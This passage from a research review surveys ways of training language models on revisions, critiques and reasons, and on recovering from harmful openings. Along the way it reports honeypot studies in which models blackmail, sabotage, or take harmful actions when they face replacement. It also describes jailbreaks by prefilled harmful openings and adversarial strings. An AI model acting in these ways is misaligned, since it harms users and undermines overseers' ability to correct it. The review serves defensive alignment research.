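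Their model first predicts which words to keep, delete, replace or insert after, and then writes the new text. To test whether history helps, they trained it to predict the next version from the latest one, two or three versions. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower is better. On Wikipedia, perplexity fell from 57.3 with one version to 53.9 with two and 50.8 with three. On code, it fell from 34.2 to 30.9 and 29.5. Three crowdworkers also rated the naturalness of 100 sampled edits on a five-point scale. Edits from the model given two versions averaged 3.2, compared with 2.5 for the model given one.

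Part of this gain probably comes from learning to restore earlier text. Wikipedia's history is full of vandalism followed by reversals, and on these reversals extra context cut the perplexity of the new text from 123.9 to 67.8. The models also learned to produce vandalism. In one sample, a model started from a plain sentence about Europe and then generated an insult to France. A team that trains on raw histories would therefore need to filter out steps that made the text worse, as it would with adjacent preference pairs.

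Most of a document also stays the same from one version to the next. In the Wikipedia data, 82% of the word-level labels were "keep". When Reid and Neubig sampled from the trained model, it almost always kept every word until they manually lowered the probability of that label. A model trained to edit listings could likewise reach a low loss by leaving nearly every word unchanged, including "freshly painted".

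The damp-flat trajectory has a real middle version, the stiff notice. An algorithm that compares only the first and last listings would miss it and produce a sequence of edits that nobody made. Saving each version as it is written avoids this and takes almost no extra effort.

### Second Thoughts, an early test on values

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct early test of edit sequences on values, using a method they call Second Thoughts. They used GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with about 350 million parameters, and three datasets that pair a bad response to a situation with a good one. Moral Stories contains stories about people acting well or badly in everyday situations. MIC contains replies to questions with a moral side, and the part of ETHICS they used contains reasonable and unreasonable excuses for refusing a request.

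Each training example contains the situation, the bad response, a separator, the edits, and the good response, in that order. A small program translates the edits into plain words (e.g. delete this, replace that with something else). The loss is computed only on the edits and the good response. After training, the model receives a situation and a bad response, and writes the edits and a new response.

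After this stage, the responses were often moral but irrelevant. For example, given a story about a boy who calls his friends pigs, the model had him tell them his favourite flavour of ice cream. Liu and colleagues therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, mainly to make responses fit the situation.

For each dataset, 99 American crowdworkers then rated how well the responses aligned with the value in question. On Moral Stories, the average rating out of 7 was 2.70 for a model fine-tuned only on good responses, 3.80 for the model trained on edits, and 4.85 for the edit-trained model after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added about as much (1.05 points) as the switch to edits (1.10 points).

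The 1.10-point gain cannot be attributed to the edits alone. Unlike the model trained only on good responses, the model trained on edits had the bad response in view throughout, and it also trained on several edit sequences for the same pair. The bad response, the extra text or the edits could each account for the gain. The last increase, to 4.85, is even weaker evidence about edits, since a team could add reinforcement learning to a model that never trained on any.

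Liu and colleagues also compared versions of their method with and without the edits, which is closer to what a training team wants to know. They conclude that breaking a change into edits helps when human-labelled examples are scarce, a narrower claim than the ratings suggest. That makes sense if a model can work out the recurring differences itself once it has seen enough pairs.

Liu and colleagues tested transfer on two smaller datasets, TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and HHH, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They report strong transfer when the model had only a few examples from the new dataset to learn from. They also tested three collections of moderated dialogue from films and Reddit, measuring how much of the reference reply's wording the model reproduced. On the first film collection, the full method scored 17.4, training on edits without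 reinforcement learning scored 14.0, and InstructGPT, a much larger model given a simple prompt, scored 11.5. The ranking was the same on the other two collections. But shared wording is a weak sign of shared values, and every trained model in this comparison used edits, so the comparison can't show how much the edits contributed. None of these tests examined how the model behaves under pressure or after further training.

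Liu and colleagues also ran a regression on the raters' party affiliation and found that politics affected the scores. Of the 297 raters, 48.5% were Democrats, 27.9% Republicans and the rest independents, so the average scores lean towards what Democrats consider moral.

### Editing in the middle of an answer

Second Thoughts must be given a bad response to correct. Newer systems train a model to write a draft and correct it in a single pass by adding special edit tokens to its vocabulary. (A cruder method, which uses a token to discard the draft and start again, belongs with recovery training.) The three systems described here were tested on prose or code, not on values, but two of them were evaluated with better comparisons than Second Thoughts was.

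Yang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable*, apply the idea to writing secure code. In their system, Stream of Revision, the model can stop at any point and write a token that marks the start of a correction. It then quotes the faulty code and writes a replacement. While the model quotes, the system blocks any token that would not match code already written. Without this rule, in about 10% of cases the model quoted code that did not exist. A separate program makes the substitution, and the user sees only the corrected code.

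The training data came from public records of real security flaws, each containing the faulty function and the programmers' fix. Yang and colleagues kept about 1,000 cases in which the fix changed one place in one function, since larger fixes often include unrelated cleanup. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the revisions and, as a control, trained the same model on the same cases with only the corrected functions as targets. The table shows how often the generated code passed an automatic security check.

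| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | C | C++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 76.0% |
| Corrected functions only | 66.5% | 78.2% |
| Revisions | 73.8% | 83.5% |

This comparison holds the final answers fixed, as a test of trajectories should, and training on the revisions brought several times the gain of training on the corrected functions alone. However, the model trained on revisions saw more text, since each revision includes the faulty code as well as the fix. The result also doesn't show that this model writes safer first drafts. In Yang and colleagues' formula, the loss covers the whole trajectory, so the model was also trained to write the faulty code. The benefit probably comes from catching flaws, and the model's answers are about 13 tokens longer.

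The skill carried over to some languages outside the training data. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 5 to 9 points on C#, Java, JavaScript and Python. Results for the other two models were mixed. CodeLlama-7B, for example, got worse at Java and JavaScript. Yang and colleagues ran the control only on C and C++, so the gains in other languages might have come from training on corrected functions.

Revising more often did little to improve the security of the model's code. When Yang and colleagues replaced supervised fine-tuning with preference training, the model revised 3.12 times as often with DPO and 2.74 times as often with SimPO, a related method that needs no frozen copy of the model, while security and general coding ability stayed about the same. Training on over 8,000 noisier examples also led to more revisions and no clear gain in security. Raising the probability of the token that starts a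 correction made outputs 1.54 times as long and improved security by 1.4 points. In a sample of 40 revised programs, a third of the revisions were unrelated to security. Counting revisions would therefore have been a misleading way to measure the model's conscientiousness.

*Reviser* trains a prose editor alongside a matched rewriter. The editor changes text by moving a cursor, deleting and inserting. Its training edits come from comparing the original and revised texts and working backwards from the end, as few human editors would. On a benchmark of editing instructions, scored on adding, deleting and keeping the right words, the editor beat the rewriter by 7.2 points with 100 million parameters and by 4.5 with 300 million. The lead came from requests to make wording more neutral. On these, the two editors scored 66.5 and 68.7 and the rewriters 49.0 and 57.2, but copying the input unchanged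 would have scored 69.1, so the editors' advantage was mostly that they did less damage. The rewriters corrected grammar more accurately and were better at leaving a text alone when it was already right.

A second experiment in *Reviser* trained models to delete their own mistakes while writing. The training sequences included a wrong word followed immediately by its deletion and the right word, with the loss masked on the wrong word. The trained models deleted an accidental repetition with a probability of about 0.86, but a plausible wrong word with a probability of only 0.05, hardly more than for a correct word (0.04). Practice on obvious slips may therefore do little to correct a phrase like "freshly painted", which is plausible but doesn't fit the landlord's facts.

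*Reviser* also provides evidence on whether invented steps can replace human ones. In its main training order, the model jumped around the text, leaving gaps and filling them later. When the order instead followed statistics from people's recorded keystrokes, the model moved the cursor far less and wrote better, though no better than a model that wrote from left to right. Training on an invented process can therefore give worse results than training on left-to-right writing. However, the human statistics were averages over many writing sessions, and training on complete recordings might give a different result.

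In *Causal Edit Serialization*, Robinson (2026) has the model point directly at positions in the text. To correct "She walk to school", it writes a token for "replace", points to the first and last words of the faulty span (here both are "walk") and writes "walks". The largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, produced a valid set of edits for 90.5% of artificially damaged texts but restored the original exactly in only 5.3%. In a separate check, exact recovery reached only 7.3% when Robinson supplied the correct locations, so finding the damage was only part of the difficulty.

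After further training on grammar, the same model changed 22.7% of 5,000 sentences. A judge model rated 619 of the changes as improvements and 382 as harmful. Robinson then accepted only edits that changed at most four characters and in which the model was confident, and the share of harmful changes fell from about a third to 15.7%. This filter could hardly be used for honesty, since disclosing the damp takes a whole sentence.

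In his last experiment, Robinson tested whether a model uses an edit in its context. He gave the model a damaged text, added a correct repair and measured how well it predicted what came next. The loss per token was 0.021 lower than with an empty repair, but only 0.006 lower than with a sham repair of the same type and size that left the text wrong. About 70% of the apparent benefit therefore came from having some edit there, whether or not it was correct. Studies that compare edits with no edits, such as Liu and colleagues', would benefit from a sham-repair control.

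### Do the edits reveal the values behind a change?

Samples from Liu and colleagues' model make it hard to accept their claim that edit steps make its behaviour easier to interpret. In one, Kevin smuggles snacks into a cinema. The model deletes "hides snacks he bought from the" and replaces the rest of the sentence, from "store" onward, with a request that a friend bring him a snack. In another, someone gives dislike of minty toothpaste as a reason not to brush their teeth. The model deletes "I do" and replaces "n't like minty toothpaste", splitting the word "don't". The edits fall where an algorithm that minimizes changes would put them, and neither sequence refers to honesty, rules or health.

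The edits did make it convenient for people to intervene. A person changed the replacement in the first example so that Kevin asks his friend to have a snack later, and the model completed the sequence with "after the movie". The alignment rating rose from 2.19 to 4.27, though the moral judgement came from the person rather than the model.

Recorded human edits contain more information about purpose, but still only a little. Reid and Neubig trained a classifier to sort Wikipedia revisions into ten kinds of intention, such as clarification or vandalism. Its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 100, was 57.8 when the underlying model had learned from single steps and about 61 when it had learned from longer histories. Even these intentions are much easier to recognise than a motive such as concern for asthmatic tenants. Reid and Neubig also found that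 the next version was easier to predict when the model could read the editor's note about the change. The note helped less when the model already had three earlier versions, but it still helped, so it contained information that the history did not.

People and models also divide up their changes differently. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, study edits that make online arguments more appropriate, for example by removing insults. Appropriateness is a social norm, so their work is closer to values than the other recent systems are. They observe that people tend to group related changes into one edit, which a reader can accept or reject by itself. When a model rewrites an argument and an algorithm recovers the edits, they are often small, scattered changes that make no sense separately.

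Llama-3.1-8B was trained to propose edits to arguments, with rewards for appropriateness, keeping the meaning, staying fluent and following human editing patterns. With all four rewards, the share of edits that passed all three checks for human-likeness rose from 54% to 67%, and a classifier accepted 42% of arguments as appropriate. With a reward for appropriateness alone, only 32% of edits passed the human-likeness checks, but the classifier accepted 90% of arguments. Rewarding only appropriateness thus got more arguments accepted, but through edits that were harder to follow.

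Readable edits can still add up to an unintended change. Ziegenbein and colleagues ran their editor on its own output for 11 rounds. Nearly all the edits stayed close in meaning to the sentence they changed, but the argument as a whole drifted away from the original. Human judges still ranked the final version first in 82% of comparisons. A listing could drift in the same way through seemingly harmless edits, from "damp in winter" to "a little damp in winter" to "some winter moisture".

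Whether edits explain a change is a separate question from whether they help in training. Stream of Revision did well with partly invented steps. The fixes were real, but Yang and colleagues chose at random how soon after the faulty code the model should detect the flaw. The training reliably supplied only the location of each fault and the text that should replace it. That may be enough for security flaws, which usually look much the same from one program to the next. But "freshly painted" can be honest in one flat's listing and misleading in another's, and the edit that deletes it is identical in both cases.

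A team that wants edit sequences to convey values should therefore have its revisers fix one fault at a time and save the text after each fix. In the damp-flat case, one step would add the disclosure and another would restore the friendly tone, so no algorithm would have to infer which words belong to which fix. The team should also include drafts that need no change. Second Thoughts trained on pairs in which the first response was always bad, and a model trained that way has seen no examples of an honest listing being left alone.

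## Training on the reasons for a revision

A written reason can explain that "freshly painted" was deleted because of the stain under the paint, which the deletion alone doesn't show. The reason might also help when the model has to advertise a car with a failing gearbox, where paint isn't relevant. A team can put the reason in a separate critique, in a hidden reasoning trace or in the final answer.

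### Three places for a reason

The first critique of the damp-flat draft mentions the stain and a tenant with asthma. It is separate from the listing, and the landlord reads neither the critique nor the draft. A team can train the model to write this critique by putting the loss on $c_1$ given $x$ and $y_0$, or it can leave the critique in the context and put the loss only on the revision $y_1$.

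A hidden reasoning trace is the working that a reasoning model writes before its answer, usually out of the user's sight. For the damp flat it might run:

> He wants the damp left out, but whoever rents this will sleep beside that wall all winter. I can keep the sun and the quiet street and still say where the damp is. He'll wonder why, so I'll add a short note.

The final listing follows. The model practises finding the reason before it commits to any wording, and the text contains no bad draft.

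The last place a reason can appear is the answer itself. The final version ends with a note telling the landlord that "an angry tenant costs more than an honest sentence". Final-output training keeps this note because it is part of $y_2$. But the reason is risky to learn from because it appeals to the landlord's interest. A model that learned it might hide any defect the tenant could never trace back to him. A note saying that the tenant needs to know about the damp before signing could accompany the same listing and give the model a different reason to learn from.

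### Reasons inside the answer

The largest measured effect of reasons on values comes from Kutasov and colleagues, who put the reasons in the answer. They turned off extended thinking (Claude's hidden reasoning) in all the datasets they compared, so "reasoning" in their results means the explanation the user reads.

The tests for blackmail, sabotage and framing are honeypots, scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. When a judge model selected transcripts in which Claude resisted similar temptations, training on them lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training worked even less well, probably because that model judged such situations poorly.

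The team then had Claude answer with extra instructions in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and removed them before training. The best instructions asked Claude to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. These are the transcripts that cut the rate to about 3%. Nearly tripling the data, to 85 million tokens, cut it to about 1%.

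Claude resists temptation in both sets of transcripts, so the sets differ in how it resists. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the better set's advantage to the ethical reasoning Claude voices in it, but their published samples suggest a less clean contrast. In the sample from the better set, Claude lists its obligations, but it also plans to document the problem and object through proper channels, which is a difference in conduct. In the sample from the plain set, Claude also gives an ethical reason for refusing to sabotage a rival system, though only briefly, in the middle of a long discussion of its goals. The better set therefore has more ethical reasoning than the plain set, and probably somewhat better conduct too.

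The team's "difficult advice" dataset, which contains advice to users about ethical dilemmas, worked as well with just 3 million tokens. In one example, nobody threatens to shut Claude down, and Claude has no tools to misuse. A security architect for a power grid asks whether to raise the share of the network that automated defences can affect without human approval from 10% to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number, because that choice belongs to the people who know the grid and are accountable for it, and suggests ways to speed up approval within the existing limit.

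The pipeline has six steps:

1. **Divide the constitution** into sections that separate prompts can address.
2. **Invent scenarios** in which a user wants help with a difficult problem and the stakes are moderately high.
3. **Draft the prompt** that the user would write.
4. **Review and rewrite the prompt**, for example by removing users who introduce themselves by name, which real users seldom do.
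5. **Answer it**, with a system prompt that encourages Claude to follow the constitution.
6. **Rewrite the answer** to fit the relevant section of the constitution as closely as possible.

Training on the result reduced misbehaviour in the honeypots to about 1%. Leaving out step 4 gave 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out step 6 gave 19%, which is hardly better than no training. That is surprising, because the answers from step 5 already came from a model with guidance from the constitution in its instructions. A similar method had been enough when the training scenarios resembled the test, but the answers apparently had to be much better when they didn't.

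It is less certain what step 6 improved, because a rewrite can change the advice, tone and length as well as the reasons, and the team did not test a rewrite that improved the advice but left out the reasons. The experiment also did not test training on trajectories, because the model never saw the draft from step 5 or the review during training. The result is good evidence that careful revision helps and fair evidence that including reasons helps, but it provides no evidence about training on the steps.

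The benefit extended beyond the honeypots. On an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, the model trained on difficult advice misbehaved less overall than the models trained on 30 or 85 million tokens of honeypots. Its reasoning also changed in the blackmail scenario, a situation that nothing in the advice data described. In a published sample, it works through five options and concludes that an AI willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down should be shut down.

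Kutasov and colleagues also taught the model reasons that weren't part of an answer, by training it on invented documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. A story's narrator can give a character's motives, which a transcript of actions leaves out. Training on a large set of both lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the advantage lasted through further reinforcement learning, but this was a weak test because that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. The team isn't sure that the motives mattered, since any stories that portray AI as kind and ethical might have worked as well.

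### Training on the critique itself

The best evidence for training on critiques comes from mathematics. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) gave a model a question and a solution that might be wrong, and trained it to reproduce GPT-4o's critique of that solution. The loss covered only the critique. In the tests, the model solved new problems without writing critiques.

Training on 50,000 critiques still made Qwen2.5-Math-7B better at solving problems, raising its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 37.8% to 57.1%. Training on GPT-4o's answers to the same questions gave 50.4%, so neither the teacher nor the choice of questions explains the 6.7-point gap. Critiques are longer than answers, but training on critiques about as long as a typical answer still gave 55.2%.

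The result may be less relevant to values if the critiques helped partly by supplying correct answers. To criticise a solution, GPT-4o often has to work through the problem again, so a critique may contain much of the correct answer. A critique such as "The draft hides the damp" does not contain a corrected listing, and a model that learned to write such critiques might be no better at writing the listing itself.

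The method worked even though some critiques were wrong. Wang and colleagues checked 50 of them by hand and found that about 20% contained inaccuracies, such as a missed error or a complaint about a correct step. Training on critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini gave an average score of 52.0%, lower than training on GPT-4o's critiques but higher than training on its answers. Nobody has shown that training on critiques of conduct also works when they are this unreliable, and many of the critiques in Constitutional AI were inaccurate.

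Training on critiques also didn't make the model a reliable critic of its own work. When Wang and colleagues had it criticise and refine its answers during the tests, it did worse than when it answered directly, because it overlooked real errors and objected to correct solutions. Adding ordinary worked solutions to the training data didn't help either. The model scored 54.8% after training on a mixture of 50,000 critiques and 50,000 solutions from another dataset, and 51.6% after training on the critiques first and the solutions second.

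Training a model to write critiques can also damage other abilities. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the same kind of GPT-4o critiques, and its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, dropped from 76.9% to 55.6%. Wang and colleagues had seen a small improvement on that test, but their model had little training as an assistant and so had less instruction-following ability to lose.

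### Reading the critique without writing it

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues avoid this damage by moving the loss. In critique-guided distillation, a small student model drafts an answer, and a larger teacher writes a critique and a refined answer. The student then trains on

$$-\log p(y_1 \mid x, y_0, c_1)$$

which is the loss for the revision alone, with the draft and critique in the context. In use, the student sees only $x$. The hope is that practice at correcting its own errors will improve its first attempts.

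The student was Llama 3.1 8B and the teacher was Llama 3.3 70B. Each method used 100,000 prompts and the same number of training steps. The average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.9% with critique-guided distillation, 43.7% with training on the teacher's direct answers, and 41.5% with training on the teacher's critiques. With critique-guided distillation, the IFEval score stayed at 76.1%, and the score on a programming test rose from 59.7% to 64.6% although the training data contained no code. A smaller student from another model family showed a similar gain in mathematics but none on more general reasoning, where it scored 33.4%, against 33.5% with the teacher's direct answers.

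The teacher's refined answers differ from its direct answers, so this comparison mixes the effect of the critique with the effect of better targets. A second comparison removes only the critique and keeps the prompts and refined answers the same. Without the critique, performance fell on every kind of test that Kapusuzoglu and colleagues show, most of all on AMC23, a set of competition problems. They call this a degradation of up to 114%. A score can't fall by more than 100%, so they must have divided by the lower score, which means the critique more than doubled the AMC23 score.

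They then tested whether the critique's content mattered. Using about 10,000 problems, they kept the drafts and refined answers fixed and replaced only the critiques with other text. The scores are averages over three runs.

| Text in the critique's place | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A critique of this draft's error | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| A fixed, generic sentence | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |
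| A real critique of some other problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |

If the student had ignored the critique, the three rows would have been about equal. The relevant critique's lead over the generic sentence is small, at two of the 40 problems on AMC23 and between one and two of the 30 on AIME24. The harm from a mismatched critique on AMC23 is larger. A critic that makes the same complaint about every listing, whether or not it fits, could therefore be worse than a generic sentence.

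The student also did best when about half of its drafts were already correct. This supports mixing in drafts that need no change, as with edit sequences.

This experiment comes closer than any other here to testing trajectories fairly, because the target answers are identical. It uses mathematics, where a critique can point to a definite error. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues say that open-ended tasks may need a different way of producing critiques.

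### Short verdicts in pretraining

Critiques usually appear late in training. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) added very short critiques to pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from general text. They divided documents into passages of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one safe or unsafe. They inserted "Safe" after a safe passage. If the passage was unsafe, they inserted "Unsafe", a category such as violence, and an end-of-text marker, so that the model would learn to stop there.

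These are verdicts with hardly any explanation. A misleading listing might be labeled as an illegal act, with no mention of the stain or the tenant's asthma.

The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens and added the verdicts at different stages. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests under two attacks. In one, the attacker writes the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. In the other, a program searches for a string of odd words that, when added to the request, weakens the model's refusal.

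| Where the verdicts appeared | Harmful opening | Added string |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| Later training only | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Putting verdicts only in pretraining gave no protection, because the later training contained none and the model stopped writing them. Most of the benefit came from verdicts in the later stage, and verdicts in pretraining added to it. In the samples, the model continues the harmful opening for a few words, writes "Unsafe", and stops. The verdict protects the user only if the model writes it while answering, so the method is closer to a built-in monitor than to a change in what the model would otherwise write.

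That makes its persistence through further training important. When the provider mixed about 30 of the original examples into any new training data and prompted the model to begin with a verdict, harmful compliance was 0% after fine-tuning on school mathematics and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Without these two precautions, which anyone who downloads a model's parameters can skip, the figures were 20.75% and 79.5%.

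Li and colleagues also tried adding a hint of about 15 words to each verdict. Compliance after a harmful opening fell to 0.3%, but it still rose to 33.5% after mathematics fine-tuning without the precautions. The hints predicted the topic of the next passage and did not explain the verdict. Training on fuller reasons might give longer-lasting protection, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Keeping or removing the reasoning trace

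A hidden reasoning trace is easier to study, because a team can delete it and leave the answer unchanged. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did this in *Conditional misalignment* while studying inoculation prompting, a way to limit the harm from bad training examples. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to connect the behaviour with the instruction and doesn't adopt it generally.

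The bad examples were false answers to trivia questions. The instruction told the model to answer trivia wrongly on purpose, as if playing a game, and to handle everything else truthfully. After training, the models answered eight open questions unrelated to trivia, such as how to make a quick buck. With the instruction still in place, a well-behaved model should answer these normally, but some of the trained models gave harmful or extreme answers.

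The researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on answers written by Qwen3-32B. When Qwen answered with reasoning switched on, it typically wrote in its reasoning traces that the user wanted a wrong answer. The researchers trained on one dataset that kept these traces and one that removed them, then compared the results with those of an earlier experiment in which Qwen had answered without reasoning.

| How Qwen wrote the answers | Length of answer | Reasoning in the training data | Misaligned answers |
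|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | At most 8 words | None | 18.4% |
| With reasoning | At least 20 words | Removed, leaving empty tags | 6.3% |
| With reasoning | At least 20 words | Kept | 3.1% |

The rate fell by 15.3 points from the first row to the last, and 12.1 of those points came before the training data included any reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the empty tags had some effect by themselves. A more obvious explanation is that the answers differed. The two experiments used different filters, so the answers in the first row are much shorter than the rest. Answers written after reasoning may also keep some of the reasoning's influence once it is removed, as Anthropic's transcripts kept some of the influence of the instructions the team had removed.

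Only the drop from 6.3% to 3.1% isolates the effect of the reasoning text. Halving the rate is useful, but the result rests on three trained models per dataset and didn't replicate in the other model tested. When Qwen3-32B was trained on DeepSeek's answers with full reasoning, 17.0% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 15% to 16% in the experiments without reasoning. The paper's main text describes this as a weaker version of the same effect, but the appendix correctly reports no reduction.

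Unlike the reasons in a revision, the reasons in these traces excuse a falsehood by presenting it as a game. The damp-flat equivalent would be a misleading listing with a trace explaining that a teacher had asked for examples of bad adverts. Training on this example could usefully stop the bad habit from spreading, but it wouldn't teach the model how to write an honest listing.

### Do the reasons drive the behaviour?

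A sceptic can accept these results and still doubt that the reasons matter, because answers with good reasons tend to come from better prompts, more careful rewriting or stronger models, and any of these could explain the improvement. The model might learn ethical explanations only as a style of writing, while something else determines its behaviour.

The best reply is an experiment that keeps the behaviour fixed and changes only the reason. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B on different sets of invented documents about the values their developer intended, then fine-tuned both on the same conversations, which expressed cheese preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One set of documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other to a liking for American things.

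The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. None of these topics appeared in the fine-tuning. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese conversations, so the full effect required both the examples and the reason for them.

This is strong evidence that a reason can determine how a model extends a behaviour to new situations. It also makes the landlord's note look more dangerous. Just as thrift and patriotism can both explain a preference for cream cheese, "an angry tenant costs more" and "the tenant needs to know" can both explain disclosing the damp, but a model could learn to act differently in other situations depending on which reason it was trained on.

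The same method also worked on a more serious problem, self-preservation. The researchers wrote guidance that explained, for instance, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement. They trained models on documents about this guidance, then on simple conversations, and tested them as email agents that discover they may be replaced. Harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with reasoning traces but no documents reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%, respectively. The documents added 41 million tokens of training, so the comparison did not use equal amounts of text. The documents still helped when the researchers increased the number of conversations to 80,000, although on Qwen3-32B the conversations with reasoning traces worked nearly as well.

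Li and colleagues also controlled for length by expanding five rules to the same length in two ways, either explaining the values behind each rule or adding more detailed rules. Both versions made the models behave better than the bare rules did, so some of the benefit of an explanation comes from having more guidance. The explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the extra rules and 2% with the explanations. For Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%.

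Reasons in the training data can therefore affect what a model learns, contrary to the sceptic's claim. But the explanation a model writes later may not be what led to its choice, and a model can reach a good answer through bad reasoning. A convincing note to the landlord is therefore weak evidence of why the model mentioned the damp in the listing.

No one has run a test like the one with cheese or the one with mismatched critiques on Kutasov and colleagues' answers, though it would be easy to do. A team could train four models on the same honest listings, each with a different kind of note to the landlord: one about the tenant's need to know, one about the trouble an angry tenant could cause, one borrowed from an unrelated listing, and one of equal length about viewing times. A useful test case is a defect that no tenant would discover, such as a past burglary that the landlord never reported.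 If the first model discloses it and the second leaves it out, the difference must come from the reasons in the notes, since the listings were identical.

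## Training recovery from a harmful beginning

In that test, all four models would train on listings that are honest from the first word, so none would practise recovering from a bad start. A language model picks each token to fit the text so far, so it usually continues a misleading opening with the rest of a misleading listing. Second Thoughts was an early form of recovery training. Most later work deals with requests for serious harm, where the right recovery is a refusal.

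### Why safety training stays near the start

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained chat models with their base models. They measured how much the two models' predictions differed at each token position in a set of harmful answers. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small after that, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

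It works because nearly all refusals begin the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Safety training therefore only had to teach the model to start refusing, since the base model could already complete a refusal.

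The trouble is that a harmful opening works the same way in reverse. Split the probability of a harmful answer $h$ into its first token and the rest:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\;\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to 0.001 but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at 0.9. The whole answer then has a probability of 0.0009, so the model looks safe in ordinary tests. But if anything supplies the first token, the model completes the answer nine times in ten. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases when Qi and colleagues prefilled the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when they prefilled 40.

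Ordinary training does little to fix the second factor. People who write example answers don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a bad opening for the scorer to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the loss function. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, training pushes that token's score up with a force of $1-p$. At the start of a refusal, $p$ might be 0.05 and the force 0.95. Twenty tokens in, the rest of the refusal is predictable, and at $p = 0.99$ the force is only 0.01. Their theorem assumes later probabilities close to 1, but the ones they measured were nearer 0.5. That is high for ordinary prose but still leaves a fair amount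 of force, so the effect is probably real but weaker than the theorem implies. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) had already given a similar explanation.

It is less clear whether the model still recognises harm after it has begun a harmful answer. In *From Shallow to Deep* (2026), a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity could tell harmful requests from safe ones before the answer began, but did little better than chance after a compliant opening. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), however, researchers interrupted harmful answers by reinserting the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model's activity at that marker distinguished harmful text from harmless text, more clearly the further the answer had gone. The two results are compatible if the model keeps the information but doesn't use it while continuing a sentence. That would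 also fit Tsui's finding that adding "Wait" made models correct errors they otherwise left alone.

### Practising the turn

The remedy that Qi and colleagues tried is simple. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on

$$-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

where $h_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer. The loss covers only the refusal. Half the time $k$ was 0, an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number up to 100. The resulting text lurches from the first step of a harmful answer straight into "I cannot fulfill your request", which no human writer would produce. To protect its other abilities, the model also trained on its own earlier answers to harmless requests.

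After this training, prefills of 5 to 40 tokens succeeded only 2.8% to 4.5% of the time. The model was also more resistant to attacks that hadn't appeared in training. An automated search for text that weakens refusals succeeded 18.4% of the time on one set of requests, down from 36.5%, and attacks using unusual sampling settings succeeded 11.3% of the time, down from 54.9%. In a general test of answer quality, the model's win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

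The original model used for comparison had no extra safety training, so the improvement might have come from the extra refusals alone. Lyu and colleagues ruled this out by training three copies of Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same requests and refusals, with the same weight on ordinary instructions, and changing only the text before the refusal. The first copy was trained with no text there, and the second with 50 tokens of a harmful answer. The third was trained with the start of a refusal followed by 50 harmful tokens, inserted at whichever of 32 random points made a harmful continuation most likely. The table shows how often each copy complied with the harmful request when harmful text came at the start of the answer or partway through a refusal.

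| Training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Partway, 25 tokens | Partway, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals alone | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery from the start | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from any point | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

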